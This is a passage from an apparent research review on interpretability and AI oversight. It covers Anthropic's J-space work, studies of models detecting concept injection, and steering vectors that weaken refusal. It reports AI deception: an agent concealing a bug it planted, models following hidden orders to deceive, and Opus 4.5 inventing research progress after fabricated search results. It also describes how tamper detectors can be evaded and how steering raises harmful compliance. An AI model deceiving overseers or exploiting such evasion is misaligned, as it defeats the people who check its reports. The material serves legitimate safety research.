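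The researchers had rescaled every change to the same size, which made the ratio of the J-space component to the remainder about four times what it is in the original vector. The 59% therefore measures the effect these directions can have at equal strength, rather than their share in an ordinary answer. In a further control, the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values, and the remainder's 5% fell to zero. This supports the conclusion that reports depend on these directions, since the remainder's small effect had apparently come from later layers rebuilding the concept in the J-space.

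They also tried *concept injection*, adding a J-lens vector such as "lightning" while the model read the user's message. They told the model that a thought might have been implanted and began its answer with a claim to have detected one. On most trials the model named the injected concept, and it did not produce the word earlier in its answer. Because the answer already claimed a detection, this test measures whether the model can identify an injected concept, which is easier than noticing one unprompted.

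The same representations also affect reasoning that the model never puts into words. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. Replacing its representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

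A model's report can also be wrong while the processing it is supposed to describe works correctly. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when the passage contained a French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

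Sometimes information enters the J-space only when the model is asked for it. To break lines at the right width, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. Number words appeared in the lens when a question required Sonnet 4.5 to give the count, but not while it was simply continuing a text. A model may therefore still be using a concept that is missing from its J-space.

### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

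For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not just block the model's next word. Around 25 vectors are typically active at once, so Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), overstates the ablation when it describes it as "deleting the J-space entirely".

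Even when the intervention covered the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical and extract answers from a passage essentially as well as before. But its performance on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero, and it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarization, translation, analogies and sonnet writing. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

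A milder ablation changed how the models described experience. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness, it normally used the language of feeling and sensation. After they removed the top ten vectors in the first third of the J-space layers, it still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical way. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 changed similarly, while control disturbances of the same size had little effect. The models also became flatter when they described other people, such as someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years, so the ablation affected writing about experience in general. We cannot determine from this result whether the original self-descriptions were accurate without an independent record to compare them with.

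The result most directly relevant to reporting concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head in the J-space layers on how strongly it amplifies J-lens vectors and whether it passes each one along in recognizable form. They call the top 1% *broadcast heads*. They then set the output of these heads to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers.

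| Measure | Broadcast heads silenced | Random heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens tokens still in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the likeliest next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (normally 0.54) | 0.09 | Slightly higher than normal |

Silencing the broadcast heads eliminated about five-sixths of the reports, but the model's top-ranked token stayed the same at 95% of positions in ordinary text. Someone reading samples of its writing would have had little reason to suspect anything was wrong.

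The experiment tested only concepts injected while the model read the user's message, which the model had to name several positions later. Information moves between positions only through attention heads, so the loss may lie in that transfer. A model with the same damage might still report a concept that was active at the position where it was answering.

Other abilities besides naming a concept are also worth testing, because removing a concept's vector can impair them even when the model can still name the concept. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that hinted at a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and removed the vector for "France" in the earlier J-space layers. The model could still name the country. But when told to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe, it named the one the sentence described about five times as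 often as before.

### Training what a model would say if asked

If a model uses the same representations to report and to reason silently, training it to say different things about a situation should also change what it does in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*.

The researchers took transcripts of the model working on 10,000 tasks, cut each one off at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" An untrained copy of the model then wrote a reflection using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers removed the principles from the examples and trained the model only on the text of the reflections. They never trained it on what to do next in the task, and they never asked it to reflect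 during the evaluations.

The researchers used two tests. In the first, an agent had failed to find a software bug, had planted one itself, and now had to report on its progress. In the second, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. An LLM graded each answer from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (full deception). After the evaluations, they ablated the J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", that had become more active through training.

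| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, vectors ablated | Trained, vectors ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement and left the untrained model unchanged, as we would expect if the training worked through those vectors. The second test gives much weaker support. There the ablation also made the untrained model more deceptive, so we should compare the two ablated models with each other. They differ by 0.25, while the intact models differ by 0.33, so about three-quarters of the benefit survived.

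In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) doubts that the training result is much evidence about the J-lens. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic invited the review. He says many theories of how language models work could have suggested the same method. For instance, training on thousands of short essays about honesty might make a model more honest in some other way. Discussing a different ablation in Anthropic's paper, Nanda also warns that removing a word's vector may simply make the model less likely to write that word, which then affects the rest of its answer. The same could have happened here, since a model that can't easily write "honestly" may be less likely to confess.

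With those reservations, the planted-bug result is evidence that reporting and acting share representations. An intervention meant only to change how a model talks about something could therefore also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues found another case, in which ablating representations of being tested changed the model's behavior as well as its comments.

### What the J-lens misses

The lens can only name concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material a model reads) shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". The researchers built an alternative that covers about 12,700 common words, including longer ones, but it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

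Coverage is uneven even for single tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. Swapping number words at normal strength never changed the answer to match. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors. The lens also yields mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers do not know whether anything reportable exists there.

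Automatic behavior is a more serious gap for overseers. The Spanish passage and the line breaks show that a model can perform a practiced task without using the J-space, and a harmful habit that training has reinforced often enough might work the same way. The researchers say they cannot predict which tasks will involve the J-space and do not claim that monitoring it is enough to catch misaligned behavior. People often give mistaken explanations of their own choices, and an earlier Anthropic study found a similar limitation in a model, whose account of how it adds two numbers had little to do with the method it used.

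Finally, a model doesn't always say what it is poised to say. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model did not mention the suspicious results, though it seems to have been able to. Instead, it described research progress that it had made up. An intact J-space is at best necessary for honest reporting, so overseers still have to check what the model tells them.

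### Objections from outside Anthropic

Anthropic also invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but list several ways the J-space differs from a human workspace.

In people, a stimulus that reaches consciousness triggers *ignition*, a sudden jump to widespread brain activity. The first draft of the paper had not demonstrated anything like it. The researchers then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network the activation settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as progress but still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

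They also thought that 25 concepts at once was a lot, since human working memory holds three or four items. The real capacity is probably smaller, because many of the tokens are related. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the J-space layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Another of their objections matters more for interventions. The theory predicts that the human workspace relies on particular neurons with long connections, concentrated in certain regions, whereas the J-space uses the same units that carry everything else the model represents. A team that edits a model therefore cannot assume that leaving a group of neurons unchanged will preserve its ability to report, and has to check how the edit affects particular directions.

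Dehaene and Naccache also note that a transformer has no activity that sustains itself between inputs, no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. These differences are relevant to whether Claude is conscious or has a sense of self, but they do not affect the results of the swaps and ablations.

In *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* (2026), Butlin, Shiller and colleagues at Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities question whether the J-space is a single thing. They find strong evidence that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but these representations might become available through several independent mechanisms and have little influence on each other. They consider the evidence from broadcast heads inconclusive because the scores are averages, so the heads might relay only fragments of the J-space. If the mechanisms are independent,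 an intervention could disrupt reports about one subject but not another, and a team would have to test several kinds of report.

### Repeating the experiments on open models

All of Anthropic's main results come from its own Claude models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. Nanda and two collaborators therefore fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps changed what the model reported, but only weakly. Instructions to think about a concept had a moderate effect on the lens, and tests of translating a word and recognizing a typo worked well. Tests of planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, and Nanda says mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model could explain the failures.

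On questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He is still convinced that models have some internal working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. The replications he lists do not include dividing concept vectors or silencing broadcast heads, the two experiments most informative about reporting.

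Smaller models may behave differently. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method's results did not replicate on that much older model. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions of experience changed. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, a public tool for inspecting open models, reproduces the spider example on a Qwen model and also supports models from the Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families.

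Most teams that can run a model and access its internals have enough compute to use the method. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten passages gave nearly as good a lens as 1,000, and Nanda's group used four passages to fit one to a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs. J_ℓ depends on the weights of every layer after ℓ, so a team that edits those weights should refit the lens before comparing the model with its earlier state. The old lens may give inaccurate readings of the new activations.

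## Can a model tell that its internals have been altered?

When Gurnee and colleagues injected concepts into Claude, they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. An overseer who wants a model to warn of tampering needs it to report an alteration when there is one, and only then, without being given a hint. Results from published tests of this ability differ sharply, and much of the difference seems to come from what the researchers altered and how they asked the model about it.

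### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models with this procedure:

1. Compute a vector for a word such as "bread", using the same "Tell me about" subtraction that Gurnee and colleagues later used.
2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on some trials. Ask whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
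3. On injection trials, steer with the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another model grade the answer. It succeeds only if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept.

The order matters in the last step because a steered model tends to write about the injected concept. If the model wrote "bread" before remarking on it, it would be inferring the concept from its own text, as any reader could.

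Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, although a model with a 3% false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in twenty.

The model did not report most injections. Weak ones usually had no visible effect, and very strong ones dominated the answer and eventually garbled it. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. On some trials it reported the injection only partway through its answer, after writing the injected word. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to produce any reports, and even then did so on only 9 of 100 trials.

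The explanation in the prompt also helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes on 20% of trials without an injected concept and 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the concept.

### Scoring reports against sham runs

A model that always answers yes catches every alteration, so a hit rate means little without sham runs to compare it with. Let H be the share of altered runs on which the model reports a change, and F the share of sham runs on which it does. One measure of how well the reports separate the two is

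d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model with H = 0.50 and F = 0.16 scores 0 − (−1) = 1. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores 0.

*AUROC* compares a score g from each altered run, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no, with the score from a sham run:

AUROC = P(g_altered > g_sham) + ½ P(g_altered = g_sham).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For yes-or-no answers the formula reduces to ½ + (H − F)/2, so Lindsey's 20% hit rate (H) with no false alarms (F) gives 0.60. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the 20% excludes trials where the model detected a thought but named the wrong concept.

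Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026) applied these measures to eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered one component inside the model as it processed each question from ordinary benchmarks, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. The component was the residual stream at one layer, an attention head or an SAE feature. Ferrara set it to zero, rescaled it, added noise to it or replaced it with another activation.

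The design, called OWMI, includes two controls besides sham runs. An *impact-matched perturbation* pushes the activation in a random direction, sized to shift the model's next-token probabilities as much as the real alteration does. Earlier studies matched random vectors by length, but a random vector of the same length usually disturbs the output less, so a model could seem to recognize a particular alteration when it was only reacting to a larger disturbance. A *text-only observer* is an unaltered copy of the model that reads the visible text and guesses whether the other model was altered. If the observer does as well as the altered model, the model's reports may contain only what a reader could infer from the text.

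Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model's reports usefully distinguished altered runs from sham runs. The AUROC of about 0.5007 comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and a statistical test put the advantage over guessing below 0.0015. The comparison covering all eight models used 508 pairs and was also at chance, with a much wider margin of error. In that comparison, Qwen2.5-7B answered no on every run that produced a readable answer, altered or sham, while Mistral-7B answered yes on 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of sham runs.

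Yet the activations did contain information about whether the model had been altered. Ferrara trained probes on examples of altered and unaltered runs, and they classified 95.8% of held-out cases correctly in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. Probes at later layers made no mistakes on 48 held-out cases. Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no", but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.86 on sham runs, where nothing was altered, and 0.62 on altered runs. Using that confidence to distinguish the two kinds of run gives an AUROC of 0.647.

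Ferrara then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of alteration, in which a random direction replaces the activation at the first three tokens. The copy reported the alteration for all 100 directions held out of training and raised no false alarms on 100 shams. Perfect scores would make d′ infinite, so the calculation treats each score of 100 as 99.5, which gives a d′ of 5.15.

Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words. That may be right, but the probes and the fine-tuned copy were trained on labeled examples of the alteration, and the ordinary models were not. Their success shows that the information was available to a system trained to detect it. The controls were also less complete than planned. Ferrara matched impact only in Qwen2.5-7B, and when the question came before the model had answered the benchmark item, the observer had no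 output to read. These gaps matter less because no model beat the shams.

### Other explanations for a correct report

An injected vector might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Godet on Mistral-22B in which steering raised "yes" answers about equally for the injection question and for control questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. However, Lindsey injected the same vectors into Claude before unrelated questions whose normal answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers.

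Macar, Lindsey and colleagues also tested this explanation on the open model Gemma3-27B. They took pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model often detected, and steered it first with A − B and then with B − A. If detection meant moving toward a single "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of the two, but it detected both in 23.3% of the pairs. Ablating the 200 features that most directly promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference to detection.

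Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models where a concept had been injected, rather than only whether one had. Their prompt contained ten labeled tokens, and they injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label or "none", and only its first output token counted. When a concept was injected, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right token 44% to 66% of the time, averaged over six sets of labels. Guessing among the ten tokens would give 10%, and a general tendency to report an injection wouldn't help a model pick the right one. The conditions were favorable, because the researchers had tuned the layer and strength of the injection and kept the 300 concepts that worked best. The models also named a token on 11% to 37% of runs with no injection.

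A model might detect that something is odd without detecting that its activations were altered. Lindsey's experiment can't distinguish the two, because both are true on every injection trial. To separate them, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but the activations are left alone. They tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms. When the only possible answers were an injection or nothing unusual, both models often labeled gaslight trials as injections. When "the prompt was manipulated" was added as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and favored the injection answer, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

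The researchers could not run the test on Claude. The result also doesn't rule out introspection in the open models, since a system could detect that its state is unusual without identifying the cause. Either way, an overseer has a practical problem, because a strange prompt could set off an alarm meant to detect tampering.

Part of the anomaly a model notices may come from the text itself. A model that has been pushed toward "bread" may assign low probability to an ordinary prompt about neural networks and infer that something is wrong. According to Macar and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that this could explain some, but not all, detections in open models. They also found that models often detect an injection and then make up what it was about.

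Any experiment that alters a model's state and then asks about it raises a further concern, *causal bypassing*, in which the intervention may produce the right report without acting through the state the report is supposed to describe. Suppose researchers inject a vector for sadness and ask the model how it feels, and it answers "sad". The vector may have raised the probability of that word directly, in which case the model could have given the same answer without representing anything about its own state.

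According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett, who named this problem, consider asking the model whether it detects an injected thought the best existing test against it. Injecting a vector for "bread" can easily make a model say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say that someone injected a thought. Naming the concept is therefore weaker evidence that the model noticed the change than reporting the injection is.

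A very simple rule could correctly detect alterations. Singh and colleagues imagine one that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. Such a rule might satisfy an overseer who only wants an alarm, if it worked reliably, but it would give no reason to trust what the model says about its goals or reasoning. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that the model represents the fact that it has a thought, rather than just having the thought.

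### Detection signals that do not reach the output

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a concept vector only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether a concept had been injected, so it had to rely on what it had stored from the first turn. They measured the probability the model assigned to "yes" instead of sampling answers.

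With a plain question, injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%, a difference that sampled answers would almost never reveal. But applying the logit lens to earlier layers revealed a strong signal from about layer 48 of 64. The gap between injected and uninjected runs was widest around layers 58 to 62, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues brought much of the signal into the output by changing the prompt. When they added an explanation of how a transformer can access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Injection changed that probability by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model tended to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Uncertainty may therefore explain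 part of the result.

The study does not establish why the signal fades. In March 2026, Macar and colleagues described a mechanism in Gemma3-27B that might be responsible. Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to vectors in different directions. Together they suppress a smaller set of later features, called *gates*, that promote the answer "no" by default. Resetting the gates to their normal values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

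The gates' characteristic response is much weaker in the base model, the version before training as an assistant. The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, first distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

Macar and colleagues also ablated Gemma's refusal direction, using the method of Arditi and colleagues. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials on which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The gates responded to injections as before, so the detection mechanism remained intact without the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. Detection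 also improved when they fine-tuned models on answers that affirmed having internal states, which supports this explanation.

An intervention can therefore improve one ability that oversight depends on while damaging another. If an edited model reported injections more often, the team might take this as a good sign, even though the same edit had removed the model's ability to refuse harmful requests.

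The September 2026 study by Zou and colleagues found a related difference in the roles of attention heads. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help choose which position. In a run without an injection, the researchers replaced the first group's outputs with those from a run with an injection at one token, and the later heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The model named the later heads' token on 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's token on 3% to 5%.

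Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that mattered much, and traced detection mainly to MLP layers. The tasks may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues injected at one earlier token, so attention had to carry the information to where the model answered, much as the broadcast heads do in Claude. In Lindsey's procedure, the vector is also present where the model answers.

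Zou and colleagues also found that the concepts models located most accurately produced changes inside the heads that lined up better with what the heads were already reading, but were not much larger. A large alteration can therefore go undetected if these heads are not sensitive to its direction.

### Training a model to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report when a concept had been injected, training them on 500 concepts and testing them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, and named the concept in 71.2%. None of the models raised false alarms on clean inputs. Some learned much less, such as Llama 3 8B, which reached only 43.3% detection.

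The models had learned to recognize only alterations similar to those they were trained to report. In a follow-up on Gemma 2 9B, detection stayed near 90% for vectors computed in other ways that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. It fell to between 1% and 9% for vectors from a different family of methods, based on the variance of the activations. The model also ignored 94% of random vectors, because its training had labeled these as cases to reject. Ferrara's fine-tuned copy reported random directions perfectly, because its training had labeled them as alterations. Someone who knew how a detector had been trained could therefore choose a vector that it would miss.

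Detection training also had serious side effects. Without steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the weight change at 90% strength preserved detection but raised the mathematics score only to 33.2%. Other kinds of light fine-tuning can also weaken refusal, so that effect may not be specific to detection training.

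Detecting a steering vector did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, and the versions trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer more often than the originals. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones still gave fluent wrong answers.

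Macar and colleagues made a much smaller change: they trained a single constant vector and added it at one layer of Gemma3-27B. The model then detected held-out concepts about 75 percentage points more often, with no false alarms. They think the vector mainly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects, and they recommend that anyone using such a method check its effect on refusal.

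### Why the results conflict

The table converts several of these results to AUROC with the yes-or-no formula above.

| Source | Model and condition | Reports when altered | Reports when unaltered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Ferrara | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Ferrara | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to report | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.50 |
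| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Same model, explanatory text added | 39.9% | 0.8% | 0.70 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Macar and colleagues | Same model, refusal ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.78 |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to report | 95.5% | 0% | 0.98 |

Model size may explain some of the difference in results, since Ferrara tested nothing above 15 billion parameters, but it can't explain all of it. Llama-3.1-8B performed at chance in Ferrara's test, yet in the experiment by Zou and colleagues the same model found the right token on 72% of injection runs when the labels were digits in order. Lindsey also found no strong relation between general capability and detection among the Claude models other than Opus 4 and 4.1.

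The type of intervention probably matters more. Models that detected alterations without special training did so almost entirely in tests that injected concept vectors, while Ferrara mostly zeroed, rescaled or replaced components without a known meaning. Zou and colleagues found that their models scored below chance when the injected vectors were random directions of the same length, and random noise barely changed the answers in the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. But models can miss concept vectors too. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B reported only 0.6% of the concept injections by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, so it would probably have done badly in Ferrara's test whatever the alteration.

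The clearest evidence that prompting can help comes from Qwen2.5-72B. Singh and colleagues found that the model almost never reported an intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured its accuracy at 55% with a plain question, where chance is 50%, and at 79% to 94% when they added any of several documents to the prompt. But in Llama-3.3-70B, adding the text about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

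The answer format may also have contributed to Ferrara's result. Ferrara required every model to reply with a structured data object, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in the larger Qwen3-235B. Finding out how much each factor contributes would require testing the same models on both concept vectors and Ferrara's alterations, with the same range of prompts.

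### Can self-report serve as an alarm?

Suppose someone alters 1% of a model's runs, or 100 out of 10,000. A model with Opus 4.1's hit rate would report 20 of the altered runs and miss 80. If it reported nothing on a given run, the probability that the run had been altered would fall only from 1% to about 0.8%. The refusal-ablated Gemma would detect 64 of the 100 but also raise about 720 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

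If a model almost never raises false alarms, its report that its internals have been altered would deserve investigation. But 100 control trials are too few to show that false alarms are this rare. An overseer would need about 3,000 control trials without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

Detecting alterations would also be harder in real conditions. The researchers often chose the layer and strength that worked best, and most of them told the model what to look for. The models also had no evident reason to hide what they detected. None of these experiments tested whether a model can detect a lasting weight edit, the change that someone downloading a modified model would most want to know about. Macar and colleagues advise treating such reports as an auxiliary signal in safety-critical settings, and the evidence doesn't support relying on them more than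 that. If overseers can read the activations, a probe trained to detect the alteration they fear is a better option, though it may, like the trained models, do poorly on unfamiliar alterations.

Concept injection is more useful for checking whether an intervention has damaged reporting. A team can inject the same concepts before and after an edit, mix in sham runs, and compare how often the model reports an injection. If the model reports only 20% of injections before the edit, detecting a fall to 10% would take about 200 injection trials on each version.

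## Why does steering toward a harmless goal weaken refusal?

Refusal was one of the first complex behaviors that researchers traced to a single direction in a model's activations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues subtracted chat models' average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones, measured at the end of the prompt. They did this at each layer and kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. Adding this *refusal direction*, r, made models decline harmless requests, and ablating it made them answer harmful ones.

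According to Li and colleagues, two groups argued in 2025 that several directions control refusal. One of them, Wollschläger and colleagues, described a cone, meaning all the sums of positive multiples of a few directions, with parts that contribute to refusal independently. One direction can then be enough to switch refusal on or off and still be only part of what the model uses to refuse. A team steering for brevity or good formatting may therefore weaken refusal even if it keeps its vector at right angles to r, which would be enough to protect refusal if it depended on r alone.

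### How much refusal the models lost

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered open models with vectors that nobody had designed to affect safety. Some were random, and others were features from a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on Llama3.1-8B. The test prompts were the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories such as fraud and malware. Without steering, the models complied with none of these requests. Another model classified the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 answers that it had labelled harmful and agreed on 94.

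*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering with random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. That range appears in the revised version and in the abstract on the ICLR website; the first version gave 2–27%. Averaged over all 100 prompts, random vectors produced harmful answers on 4.6% of trials in Llama3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

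Steering with SAE features weakened refusal about as much, also 4.6% in Llama3.1-8B. Of the 1,000 features tested, 817 broke refusal on at least one prompt and 353 on at least five. (One figure caption still gives the second count as 668, from the first version.) The worst feature, which Goodfire labels as relating to modal verbs that express possibility, broke refusal on 35 prompts. Other features that broke refusal concerned lists of options and brand identity. A feature for Portuguese had its intended effect but also made the model comply with a request it had previously refused.

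Eighteen percent of the features broke refusal on none of the 100 prompts. If every feature had the same independent 4.6% chance of breaking refusal on each prompt, fewer than 1% would have had that result, so some features are clearly more harmful than others. But Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that broke refusal in one category was often hardly more likely than average to do so in another, so a team can't conclude that a feature is safe by trying it on a few harmful prompts. Some steered answers also began with a disclaimer or a fictional framing before giving the harmful content.

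*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors with practical uses, which a developer is more likely to deploy than random vectors or arbitrary features. To reduce needless refusals, the researchers paired 100 harmless instructions with the start of a compliant answer and the start of a refusal, and extracted the direction that separated the two. To get answers in JSON, a structured data format, they compared questions with and without a request for that format. The first vector cut Gemma-7B-it's refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON in all three models.

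Refusals of harmful requests also fell. The table shows refusal rates on SorryBench, a set of harmful questions, as measured by two automatic judges. One is a Mistral model fine-tuned to classify whether an answer complies with the request, and the other is a small RoBERTa classifier that detects rejections.

| Model | Judge | Unsteered | Steered to comply | Steered to write JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
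| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | RoBERTa | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RoBERTa | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemma-7B-it | Mistral | 90% | 68% | 85% |
| Gemma-7B-it | RoBERTa | 85% | 53% | 70% |

The drop from 86% to 30% is the largest in the table, but its size depends heavily on the judge. The unsteered model's refusal rate is 86% under one judge and 25% under the other. Steering reduced refusal in every case under both judges.

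How the researchers chose the steering strength may also have enlarged the drop in refusals. They looked for a strength that kept answers good while producing few refusals, and according to their appendix, they measured those refusals on harmful SorryBench questions. A developer who only wanted fewer needless refusals would have tuned the strength on harmless prompts and might have chosen a lower one. But the damage also appeared on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the share of harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 2% to 38.5% on 400 harmful requests.

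The JSON result is smaller but more surprising, because formatting has no obvious connection with safety. The losses measured with the Mistral judge were only three to five points, which could be mostly noise. But on HarmBench, JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5% (46 of 400).

The compliance vector, by contrast, points from refusing to complying, so it is a reversed refusal direction measured on harmless prompts. Its effect suggests that these models refuse harmless and harmful requests in largely the same way. Xiong and colleagues built a new vector by replacing half the harmless instructions with harmful ones paired with refusals. With this vector, 5% of the model's answers on HarmBench were harmful, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering. The new vector still cut refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 1%.

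### Losses that ordinary tests miss

Tests of general ability again showed little of the damage. At the strength Korznikov and colleagues used, steering lowered Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 1%. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the compliance vector even improved the general quality of answers, as judged by GPT-4.

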